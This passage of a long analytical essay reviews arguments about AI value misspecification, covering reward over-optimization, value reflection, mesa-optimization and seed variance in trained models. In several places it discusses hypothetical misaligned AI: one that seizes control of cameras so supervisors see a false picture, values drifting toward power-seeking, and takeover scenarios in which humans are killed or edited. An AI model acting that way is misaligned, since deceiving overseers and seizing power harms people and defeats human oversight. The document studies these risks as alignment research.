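To describe the curves, they measured how far optimization had moved the answers from the original model by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed

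score = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* is the initial rate of improvement and *b* determines how quickly over-optimization sets in. The original model's average score is zero. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, chosen purely for illustration, the score is 1.6 at *d* = 2 and reaches its maximum of 2.5 at *d* = 5. By *d* = 8 it is back to 1.6, and at *d* = 10 it is zero, so all that optimization has produced answers no better than the original ones. At *d* = 12 the score is −2.4.

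Reaching such distances by sampling alone takes a very large number of answers, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. A thousand answers correspond to a *d* of about 2.4 and 60,000 to about 3.2, while *d* = 5 would require roughly 200 billion. A less accurate proxy has a larger *b* and an earlier peak. With *b* = 0.25, the maximum is only 1 and occurs at *d* = 2, after about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they tested it on up to 60,000.

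For reinforcement learning, the best fit was *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores and less over-optimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimization but didn't over-optimize more, which surprised the researchers. The KL penalty that Kwa and colleagues later analysed worked like stopping training early and didn't measurably improve the trade-off, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

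Random errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall, because with them a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible. If longer answers were better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the language model then produces answers longer than anyone wants. The researchers had seen this in other experiments. The proxy's error here grows with answer length, so the gold score can collapse without heavy-tailed random errors.

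The experiment is good evidence that a learned measure can be helpful under moderate optimization but harmful under stronger optimization. It is indirect evidence about an AI's final goals, because the proxy was a separate model used to grade answers, and nothing in the experiment shows that the language model came to want high grades. The gold model was also not a human. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can. Their fitted values come from GPT-3 models, so they can't show how much optimization a 2026 system would tolerate. The 2025 theorems of Majka and El-Mhamdi can't show this either, because they concern probability distributions and not any particular system.

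### Faces without noses

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace doubts that "fragile" is the right word for what Yudkowsky describes. His examples set one component of human value to zero, and she thinks they show little about smaller errors. She compares values to human faces, which could also be called fragile because a face without a nose looks nothing like a normal one. Image generators still learned to produce convincing faces from photographs, without being given a definition of a face, and they almost never leave out the nose. She recalls once seeing a face made of neon green goo, but expects developers could make such failures very rare.

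In her view, a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a system that learns from many examples makes other kinds of mistakes. She suspects that the idea of fragility dates from a time when people expected to write an AI's values by hand, and that they didn't reconsider it when deep learning arrived.

Grace adds that human values are a region rather than a single point. People's values differ, and one person might reach different values depending on how their thinking went. An AI with values inside this region would be no worse, on average, than leaving the future to some other human. She can't think of a slight difference that would be catastrophic, and asks whether it would be a disaster if an AI valued satisfaction a little too much compared with joy.

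One version of her claim can be proved. Suppose an AI's scores for possible worlds are always within 1 point of the correct human scores, and the best world's correct score is 100. The AI will give that world at least 99, so any world it chooses instead must also have an AI score of at least 99, and therefore a correct score of at least 98. The loss can be no more than twice the AI's largest error, however hard it searches.

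Critics of the face analogy accept this but expect training to produce values that are right in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few unusual ones. Suppose an AI scores every world correctly except one in a billion, and gives that worthless world the highest score, 101 points. Its average error is tiny, and anyone who checked a thousand random worlds would probably find no fault. But an AI that looks for the highest score will choose the worthless world. In the critics' own example, an AI that learns from human approval takes control of the cameras, so that its supervisors see a thriving world whatever is really happening. It would have received the same approval in training whether things were good or merely looked good. People with quite different values would all object to this if they knew, so the variety of human values doesn't make the error harmless.

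An image generator produces typical faces, similar to the photographs it learned from, whereas an AI that pursues a goal picks whatever scores highest. A closer comparison would be to search for the image that a network rates as most face-like, and critics pointed out in 2022 that this image isn't a face. Copying typical examples also can't be enough for tasks where the aim is to do better than any human, since no examples exist. And people notice a bad face at a glance, but they may approve of a plan whose flaws they don't understand.

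Best-of-*n* sampling connects the two positions. With *n* = 1 the language model gives a typical answer, as an image generator gives a typical face, and as *n* grows the process comes closer to choosing the highest-scoring answer possible. Gao and colleagues found that a moderate amount of selection improved the answers and that a great deal made them worse. So Grace's case holds if errors stay small in every situation the AI can bring about, or if the AI's behaviour stays similar to the behaviour it learned from. Her critics' case requires only one large error in the AI's values, and an AI that searches widely enough to find it and acts on the resulting score.

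### How hard an AI would search

Grace also questions whether AI systems would search like this. Always finding the best option is computationally impossible, so all real agents fall short of it, some much further than others. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A somewhat better optimizer might open the windows, and a nearly perfect one might remodel the house and build a mining empire to hold that temperature. Grace can imagine useful systems near the lower end that tidy a house or run a social media account by following a huge number of learned responses, without looking for new ways to reach a goal. She adds that if strong optimization leads to nasty surprises, customers have a reason to buy systems that do less of it. An AI that cared only about the near future would also have less reason to remake the universe, just as a chess player trying to win a timed game doesn't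 spend that time raising money for better training.

Her critics answer that it depends on the difficulty of the task. A system can drive a car across town without new strategies, but to prevent all disease it would have to find strategies that humans haven't. Competition also makes tasks harder. A campaign whose opponent has a very capable AI needs a more capable one to win the election.

Carlsmith puts his hope in AIs that don't optimize hard for long-term outcomes. The commercial pressure Grace describes would favour such AIs only if customers noticed the damage from harder optimizers while it was still small enough to repair. An AI that made its results look good on camera would give customers no such warning.

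## What reflection does to partly human values, 2011 to 2025

Grace and her critics ask what would happen if an AI acted on the values training gave it. But those values can also change after training. Like people, an AI may revise its values when it learns that its assumptions about the world were wrong, or when it thinks about what its preferences have in common. If it starts with a mixture of human and inhuman preferences, either process could strengthen the human ones or remove them.

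### When the world turns out to be different

A child may want to stand on the spot where a rainbow touches the ground. Then she learns that a rainbow is sunlight reaching her eyes from raindrops at a certain angle, and that her brother, further along the road, sees it come down in another field, so the spot she wanted doesn't exist. She might want to stand in the spray of a garden hose with colours all around her, or to see as many rainbows as possible, or she might lose interest. Her old wish doesn't determine which of these she should want instead.

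de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of situation an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its picture of what the world consists of, and programmers may define its goal in terms of things in that picture. If the agent adopts a better picture, the goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc imagines an AI that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. In a quantum picture atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the AI has to decide what its goal means before it can make plans.

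Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the AI's own inputs, which stay the same even if its beliefs about their source change. AIXI, for example, maximizes a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the world, not the signal, and the agent might manipulate whatever produces the signal.

De Blanc tries to translate the goal instead. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to be at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc looks for a table that matches each cell in the new model to one in the old model, with probabilities where necessary, and a second table that translates back. The tables are good if translating a new cell into the old model, predicting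 the effect of a step there and translating the result back gives the same answer as predicting it directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same observations. A search program adjusted the tables to make the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence, as small as it could.

In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, the new second cell matched the old second, and the new fourth matched the old third. The new middle cell matched the old second and third cells with a probability of about one half each. A new cell's value is the average value of the old cells it matches, so only the right end has any value. The agent goes there, as most people would expect.

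The same table gives a less obvious result for an agent that wants to be in the third of the four cells. In the new corridor, the middle cell is worth about 0.5 and the fourth is worth 1, so the agent goes to the fourth. "Third from the left" and "next to the right end" described the same cell in the old corridor, so the agent had never needed to choose between them. The translation keeps only "next to the right end". A programmer who had meant "third from the left" would find that the goal had changed, although nobody had altered it and the agent had made no mistake about the corridor.

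De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. He notes that people face ontological crises too, and suggests studying how they resolve them. Many such crises do little harm. Parents who learn that their children consist of atoms go on loving them, because their new model of the world still contains something that looks and behaves like a child. An AI's concern for people could survive a change of model for the same reason. The danger is greater for concepts that the new model could translate in several ways. For example, "what this person wants" could come to mean what she says she wants, what she chooses, or what she would choose if she knew more.

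### When scattered preferences become a principle

A man might finish everything on his plate, repair old radios, turn off the lights in empty rooms and keep his late father's refrigerator running. He notices that nearly all these habits save resources, and he makes saving resources his principle. He can now answer questions that his habits left open, such as whether to replace his boiler. But the refrigerator uses far more electricity than a new one would, so the principle also implies that he should scrap it. Nobody has persuaded him to care less about his father's things, but his principle doesn't take that feeling into account.

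The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this process value systematization (*Value systematization*, 2023) and defines it as learning to represent one's earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. An agent has to balance simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping the values it already has. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about total welfare. Along the way, someone who valued honesty for its own sake might conclude that it matters only as a means, and start lying whenever a lie is useful.

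Ngo expects advanced AIs to begin with a mixture of values that earned high reward in training, such as obedience, honesty, curiosity and appearing trustworthy. He thinks their behaviour will be broadly acceptable at first. Later, an AI that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might combine the two into a desire for influence over people. Curiosity and a liking for new tools might become a desire for power. This process, systematization, can also help, as when obedience and human morality combine into doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. Ngo worries because the result is hard to predict or detect.

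Some of this could happen during training, because gradient descent tends to favour simple solutions. It could also happen after training, when an AI reasons about an unfamiliar situation. Ngo compares this to a politician who sincerely promises to govern well but only thinks seriously about what to do with power after winning the election. Tests before deployment would not reveal a goal that the AI had not yet formed.

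However, Ngo doubts that the process would end with squiggles. An AI with partly human values would see a universe of squiggles as undesirable, so it would have to care very little about keeping its values to end up there. He expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than humans about changing their values, because they have more capacity and data and less need to simplify. The simplest goals for a superintelligence also may not be about molecules, since its picture of the world would contain concepts at many scales. "Maximize power" might be about as simple as "maximize squiggles" and much closer to what the AI wanted before. Even human flourishing might not be much more complicated. Ngo's account therefore gives more reason to expect dangerous goals than alien ones, because someone who knew that an AI liked tools and curiosity could trace its desire for power back to them.

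A commenter on Ngo's essay asked why an agent would replace its values. Someone who loves Alice and Bob may try to improve the whole economy for their sake, and can check from time to time that this still helps them. Ngo replied that separate values often give no clear answer when they conflict. People who follow moral rules may approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one, disapprove of pushing someone onto the tracks to stop it, and also believe that using a lever makes no moral difference. He expects very capable minds to notice and correct such confusions. The commenter answered that people in this position still act on whichever value is stronger at the time. Ngo accepts that his account is very speculative.

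Evidence from humans suggests that intelligence alone does not produce a strong urge to systematize. *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, a discussion of Ngo's essay, quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people stories about disgusting but harmless acts and asked whether the acts were wrong. University of Pennsylvania students often set aside their disgust because nobody had been harmed. In one story a man does something sexual with a dead chicken before cooking it, and the students were the only one of twelve groups in which a majority (73 per cent) tolerated this. When Haidt asked working-class adults a few blocks away why this was wrong, many were baffled that anyone needed a reason. The habit of deriving moral judgments from one principle seems to depend heavily on education and culture, so training may determine how strong the habit is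 in an AI.

People can also acquire simple values from institutions. *Value Capture*, an article in a philosophy journal, describes people who adopt an institution's metrics as their own values. Their values become clear and coherent, but also narrower, because institutions favour what is easy to measure on a large scale. Greater coherence therefore does not show that an agent has understood its earlier values better.

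### Would a little kindness be enough?

A superintelligence might need only a tiny share of its resources to keep everyone alive and comfortable. Humans might then survive even if only a trace of human values remained after it reflected on its values. In 2022 and 2023 Soares and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how likely this was.

Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that really caring about others is useful in human society because people can often detect those who only pretend to care. He grants that if developers could easily instil similar caring in an AI, it might cooperate with people even without human taste in art or humour. But he doesn't expect such caring to be easy to instil.

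Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a completely indifferent AI would have no reason to leave the energy stored in living things unused, even if the sun offered far more. If the AI enclosed the sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence could also build a rival, and killing them would probably be easier than guarding against that. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses survive because some people like them. He thinks that getting an AI to like humans even a little, in a way that lasts as it reflects and grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

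Christiano replied that Soares should estimate how much the AI would gain by not keeping humans alive. He guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI by about a month, which would reduce its resources very little over the long run. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they doubt exist. When human survival takes so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against it would matter more than the reasons Soares gives.

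Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent rather than 99. He worried less about indifference than about other causes. For example, warring AIs might destroy the human habitat to gain a few days' advantage, and a weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to defeat them. He still thought a takeover should be avoided, even if everyone survived it.

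Their disagreement then turned to where a tiny preference for human survival might come from. Christiano argued that humans, the only example of highly intelligent minds, devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want, though they evolved without any deliberate effort to make them do so. He also argued that a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of history that made humans kind, including the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano thought the list counted against Yudkowsky's conclusion, because if many separate factors each add some kindness, other minds will probably have a few such factors too.

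He also pointed out that developers train AIs to imitate kind people and to please their users. The counterargument he found most convincing was that natural selection shaped human kindness before people were very intelligent, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become smarter. If kindness made an AI perform worse in training, enough training would remove the kindness. But he saw little reason to think kindness was a disadvantage in the situations developers use for training.

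Soares answered that there are many ways to care about a weaker creature's preferences, and that most would not give people a future they wanted. He guessed that humans who met a young alien species would not just grant its wishes, and would probably try to teach it the meaning of friendship. Similarly, he argued, an AI would have its own ideas about how to improve humans. Christiano found this misleading. He argued that someone who tries to help creatures and finds that they hate it can try something else, and doesn't need a complete theory of what they would want after long reflection to avoid killing them. After the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI might keep existing people and change them to suit itself instead of killing them all.

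Another participant doubted that kindness would survive reflection even if an AI had it. People once cared about the wishes of gods, and those who stopped believing in them did not feel that they had become cruel. An AI might similarly decide that "existing agents" and "preferences" were confused concepts. A critic replied that an AI with any kindness would foresee an outcome that horrified it and steer its reflection elsewhere. This reply favours humans, but it uses the same reasoning that leads Häggström to expect a paperclip maximizer to keep its goal.

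The comparison with gods is also weaker than it looks. People stopped caring about the gods because they concluded that the gods didn't exist, and no advance in physics will show that humans don't exist or don't mind dying. But the AI might still change its mind about which beings deserve special consideration.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), on their book's website. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from everything it reads, but argue that even if it devoted a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", its other preferences would distort that aim. Humans want to preserve nature, but with enough power they would probably get rid of mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would likewise probably want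 to edit them.

The phrase "partly human values" can also mean many things. Yudkowsky and Soares give several illustrations, which they don't offer as predictions. An AI might grant every wish, including one for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that all animals matter nearly as much as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

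Their strongest point is that preferences interact. Christiano's estimate shows that an AI could leave people alone while giving up very little of its resources, but not that it would want to. An AI that preferred edited humans to the existing ones might edit them even if leaving them alone took no resources at all. But people survive in several of the illustrations, so these support the prediction of a bad future better than the prediction that everyone dies. Christiano's point about consulting people also rules out some of the illustrations. An AI that changed course whenever people objected would not hold them to outdated values, though it might still grant a disastrous wish.

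### Applying the argument to humans

If small differences in values become enormous after reflection and extreme optimization, people should perhaps fear each other as well as AI. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why a person with unlimited power would be safer than an AI. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with futures that Yudkowsky considers nearly worthless, such as repeating the best experience forever or living in a machine that supplied perfect experiences. If they kept these views on reflection, they would be like paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

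Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that run together through a city and end up far apart. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But taken to extremes, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with blissfully drugged rats, and a religious morality might have people sing hymns for ever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Reflection may not resolve such differences. Yudkowsky argues that the world corrects false beliefs, because predictions based on them fail, but doesn't correct goals in the same way. Soares expects an early AI's final goals to depend on how it resolves its internal conflicts, and Carlsmith observes that the same is true of humans.

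People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, so two people have much closer starting points than a human and an AI. Carlsmith asks how close is close enough. He calls the idea that humans would converge with reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Without that hypothesis, the argument could lead someone to distrust everyone else, and even the person they will be tomorrow. Carlsmith says such distrust is not Yudkowsky's view, and he does not adopt it himself. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would, and he treats the problem as a reason to question the assumptions behind it.

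Hanson's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Overcoming Bias makes a similar objection about future generations. If nobody can predict what a changed mind will want, and hardly any minds contain anything of value, the book's argument also counts against human descendants whose values have changed through culture or natural selection. These descendants would be more numerous and powerful than any people who had stayed the same, and by the book's reasoning would kill those people. Hanson thinks the argument therefore proves too much. Some people he spoke to answered that AIs would change faster. He replied that human culture also changes quickly, and that he sees no reason to care about clock time rather than the number of events the minds live through.

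A reader of the review answered with a comparison to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a good engine, and random changes to a blueprint will make an engine fail, but engineers who understand engines can improve them. Similarly, people who value fun can deliberately raise or build others who value it. This is a good reply for changes that people understand and choose, but it doesn't fully answer Hanson, because much past cultural change was neither planned nor understood.

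Another reply is that humans give weight to each other's wishes. In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one commenter argued that if sharing the world with agents who have different values were bad for us, population growth would be too. But he doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. An opponent answered that people in ordinary life share many concerns and mostly care about one another for their own sake, and that a world in which 90 per cent of people didn't care about others in this way would be terrible. The first commenter thought that even selfish people would usually obey laws and trade, because they depend on others who could punish them.

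That dependence would disappear if a single agent could take whatever it wanted. Carlsmith's problem concerns such an agent, whereas the people in the population example each have limited power. Human generations have also changed gradually, with the old raising the young and no generation able to determine the future permanently. Someone who wants to keep the argument against AI without condemning all human change can therefore point to this difference in power and to the greater similarity between humans. But this reply also counts against giving a human unlimited power, unless that person's concern for others would survive reflection.

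## How training leaves goals underdetermined, 2000 to 2026

How an AI revises its values depends on its initial values, which come from training. Premise 1 of the argument for alien values is that training underdetermines these values, because many different final goals would produce the behaviour that it rewards. Computer scientists had already encountered this problem in 2000, when they tried to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour.

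### Inferring goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns behaviour that gets a high total reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell instead took an agent's behaviour as given and looked for the reward functions under which no other behaviour would do better. Someone might use such a method to learn from a taxi driver's routes how much he cares about time and fuel.

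Many reward functions fit the same routes. One gives every action the same reward, such as zero, which makes all routes equally good, including the driver's. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling all of a driver's rewards wouldn't change his choices. But a driver who always takes the motorway may like high speeds or dislike traffic lights, and these preferences could lead to different routes on a day when the motorway is jammed. In principle, an observer could settle such questions by watching him choose the best route under every possible arrangement of roads and traffic.

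Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this remedy fails for agents that make mistakes. They describe such an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns the reward function into behaviour, errors included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose a woman orders tea every morning. She may want tea and be good at getting what she wants, hate tea and be so bad at planning that she always ends up with it, or want nothing and order tea out of habit. Watching her for more mornings would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same order.

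Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't help identify an agent's goals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such program must contain enough information to generate the behaviour. Once the behaviour is described, a few more instructions can specify an agent with no goals, or one whose only goal is to do exactly what it does. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions, so the tea-lover and the tea-hater are about equally simple. A realistic account of a person is longer, because it also has to specify which of her choices are errors and how large the errors are.

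Armstrong and Mindermann's result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest program. Their arguments that realistic accounts are long are also mostly qualitative. They don't conclude that goals are unknowable. People often agree about what someone else wants, which they attribute to shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour.

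Choosing the wrong explanation doesn't lead to wrong predictions as long as the planner stays the same. The difference matters if the agent gets better at planning, because the tea-hater would then stop ordering tea. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a cleaning robot with a similar problem. The robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and it mistakenly believes that the dirt it cleans up ceases to exist. It does well in training but stops cleaning once it learns that the dirt still exists.

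### Two goals in one maze

An agent's goal can be unclear even if the agent plans perfectly. Suppose a robot moves one square at a time on a five-by-five grid, a version of a maze that Hubinger and colleagues describe. In each round of training, one square contains a red door. Reaching the door ends the round and earns one point, which shrinks by a tenth with every step, so a door four steps away is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

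A robot whose goal is to reach doors and a robot whose goal is to reach red things will both take the shortest path to a red door. Both robots then start on a grid where a blue door is two steps away, a red bucket is four steps away, and reaching either object ends the round.

| The robot's goal | Red door, 4 steps (training) | Blue door, 2 steps | Red bucket, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0 |
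| Reach something red | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Half of each | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The first robot goes to the door and the second to the bucket. The third, which has a mixed goal, also goes to the door. All three behaved the same way in training. A robot might give a weight of *w* to doors and 1 − *w* to redness. These weights add up to 1 at a red door, so every value of *w* from 0 to 1 fits the training perfectly. On the new grid, the robot chooses the door if 0.81*w* is greater than 0.66(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above about 0.45.

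More varied training would help. If the developers add rounds in which a blue door and a red bucket are equally far away, only robots with *w* above 0.5 will always choose correctly. A robot with *w* = 0.6 would still choose a bucket one step away (0.36) over a door six steps away (0.32), so the developers might then train on every possible arrangement of one door and one bucket. That would rule out every *w* below about 0.68. The remaining robots would always choose correctly on this grid, but some would choose wrongly on a larger one, where a door can be much further away than a bucket. Training can therefore narrow the range of goals a great deal without reducing it to one, and the remaining errors occur in situations unlike those in training.

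### Objectives inside a trained network

The robots in the maze have goals by assumption. Hubinger and colleagues considered when a trained network would have one. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highest by an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A network might similarly follow learned rules without pursuing a goal. But if planning improves a network's score in training, gradient descent may produce a network that plans, and that network would have an objective of its own.

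Developers choose what training rewards, but they don't directly choose the objective the network learns. Training adjusts a network according to its output, so the score can favour one objective over another only if the two lead to different output. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a training environment in which pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns on the lamp, and the reward depends only on the light. A network whose objective is light and one whose objective is button presses will both press the button as often as they can. An observer could tell from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp, but the delay makes no difference to training because both networks already get the highest possible score.

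In two further examples, a cleaning robot has an objective closely related to cleaning but still behaves badly. A robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors may scatter the dust so that it can sweep again. One whose objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner may start vacuuming the soil of a potted plant. Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to evolution, as Yudkowsky and Soares later did, but they warn that the analogy would fail under close scrutiny.

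Hubinger and colleagues concluded that most networks whose objectives do well in training will have the wrong objective, because many objectives fit and only one is right. This counting argument depends on how training selects among those objectives. The examples support only the weaker claim that a good training score does not show which objective a network has. Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments, and they described the conditions under which networks become optimizers as very poorly understood.

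### A hundred runs of one language model

Early experiments on repeated training addressed narrower questions than what an AI wants. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early Google language model, 100 times on the same task. BERT had to read two sentences and judge whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All 100 runs started from the same pre-trained BERT and used the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small component that turned BERT's output into one of the three answers.

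The models were right on 83.6 to 84.8 per cent of new sentence pairs of the same kind. They also tended to make the same mistakes, and two models chosen at random agreed on 93 per cent of the pairs on average.

McCoy and colleagues then used a second test, designed to catch shortcuts. In the training data, a sentence often implies another that uses the same words, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. This shortcut fails when the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On sentences like these, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19 per cent, while guessing would have been right half the time. The range was wider, from 4 to 76 per cent, for sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists".

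Accuracy varied almost as widely on three other sentence types, but much less on most of the thirty types in the test. No model, for example, was right more than 4 per cent of the time when the first sentence was passive. Training therefore let some behaviour vary between runs, but produced other behaviour, including some errors, in almost every run.

McCoy and colleagues think the runs vary because many different sets of weights solve the training task equally well, and small accidents determine which one a run reaches. They suggest using more varied training examples, or a type of model with a stronger tendency towards the right kind of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a later study of the same models, divides them into a group that used grammar with some success and a group that treated a sentence more like an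 unordered bag of words. The two groups also occupy separate regions of good solutions in the space of possible weights.

### Underspecification

McCoy and colleagues repeated only the last stage of training, and they guessed that repeating pre-training too might produce even more variation. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues repeated both stages and looked for the same problem in other fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Such models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

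They introduce the idea with a standard model of an epidemic, in which the early growth rate is *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is how long the person remains infectious. Suppose the early case numbers imply a growth rate of 0.3 per day. That rate fits a disease with *β* = 1.3 and *D* = 1 day, but also one with *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 10 days. About 3 per cent of the population are infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 40 per cent at the peak of the second. The early case numbers cannot distinguish the two, but other information can, such as how long patients stay infectious.

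In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. On average, two models disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

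For language, D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained a larger version of BERT five times and then trained each copy 20 times on several tasks. One task was to rate how similar two sentences were. The 100 resulting models did this about equally well, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between a model's ratings and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun referred to, models from the same pre-training run tended to have similar gender associations. Pre-training had thus left differences that further training did not remove, as McCoy and colleagues had suspected. A model's accuracy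 had little relation to its reliance on gender, so developers could in principle choose a less stereotyped model without losing accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where training rewards the wrong thing. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, so a classifier trained on such photographs can score better by relying on the ink. Training favours this shortcut in every run, and someone who knew about the marks could predict it. An AI that learned to seek approval from its human raters would be similar, because the approval itself earned the reward. With underspecification, the training data don't favour the unwanted solution, and runs may differ for reasons as arbitrary as the order of the examples.

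### Repeated runs in 2025 and 2026

BERT is tiny by today's standards, and there is little evidence on newer models. As *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes, researchers rarely compare several runs of a large model because even the later stages of training are expensive. Most studies that repeat all of pre-training use small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million weights. Training generally went similarly across the runs, apart from a few outliers.

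Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models from different training runs. The models first became more alike, then moved sharply apart, and later slowly became more alike again. In this last phase, the larger models recovered their similarity faster, and the smaller ones never fully recovered it. This suggests that size makes runs more consistent, at least on ordinary text. But McCoy's models had also agreed on ordinary sentences, and Fehlauer and colleagues found less agreement about rare words.

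*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a more recent comparison, in which researchers trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. Two runs scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, but the share of answers missing the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. As in McCoy's experiment, training produced some traits consistently and left others to vary. Three runs are too few to show how large the variation usually is. The researchers estimated the score's standard deviation at 4.4 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

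### How much this supports alien values

These experiments measured habits and skills, and none shows that a model had a final goal. They still make premise 1 plausible. If training on hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs can fail to determine whether a model uses word order, training could also fail to determine which of several goals a more capable system pursues.

These papers give much less support to premise 2, that most of the goals that fit the training are inhuman. The unintended solutions in the experiments were a rule about shared words and a set of stereotypes about jobs, both of which are easy to recognize and trace to the training data. The theoretical examples are similar: robots that like red things or dust. However, researchers found the solutions in the experiments with tests designed to find them. A model that relied on something no human would think of might pass all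 such tests, so the lack of bizarre examples is only weak evidence that bizarre solutions are rare.

The experiments also don't show that training picks at random from all the solutions that fit the training data. Even if the seed is arbitrary, the training procedure may strongly favour some results over others. Nearly all of McCoy's models failed on passive sentences in the same way, which would not have happened if they had been an even sample of all the possible ways to treat those sentences. In the epidemic example, D'Amour and colleagues also found that the forecasts depended heavily on where the fitting procedure started.

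Agreement between training runs doesn't prove that the data determine the goal, because training may favour the same wrong solution every time. Developers could still use that agreement to predict the results of similar runs. If they trained a small system ten times and got the same odd goal each time, they would have good reason to expect it in the eleventh run, even if they couldn't explain why training favoured it. They would have less reason to expect it in a much larger system.

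## Whether learning from human text gives human goals, 2020 to 2026

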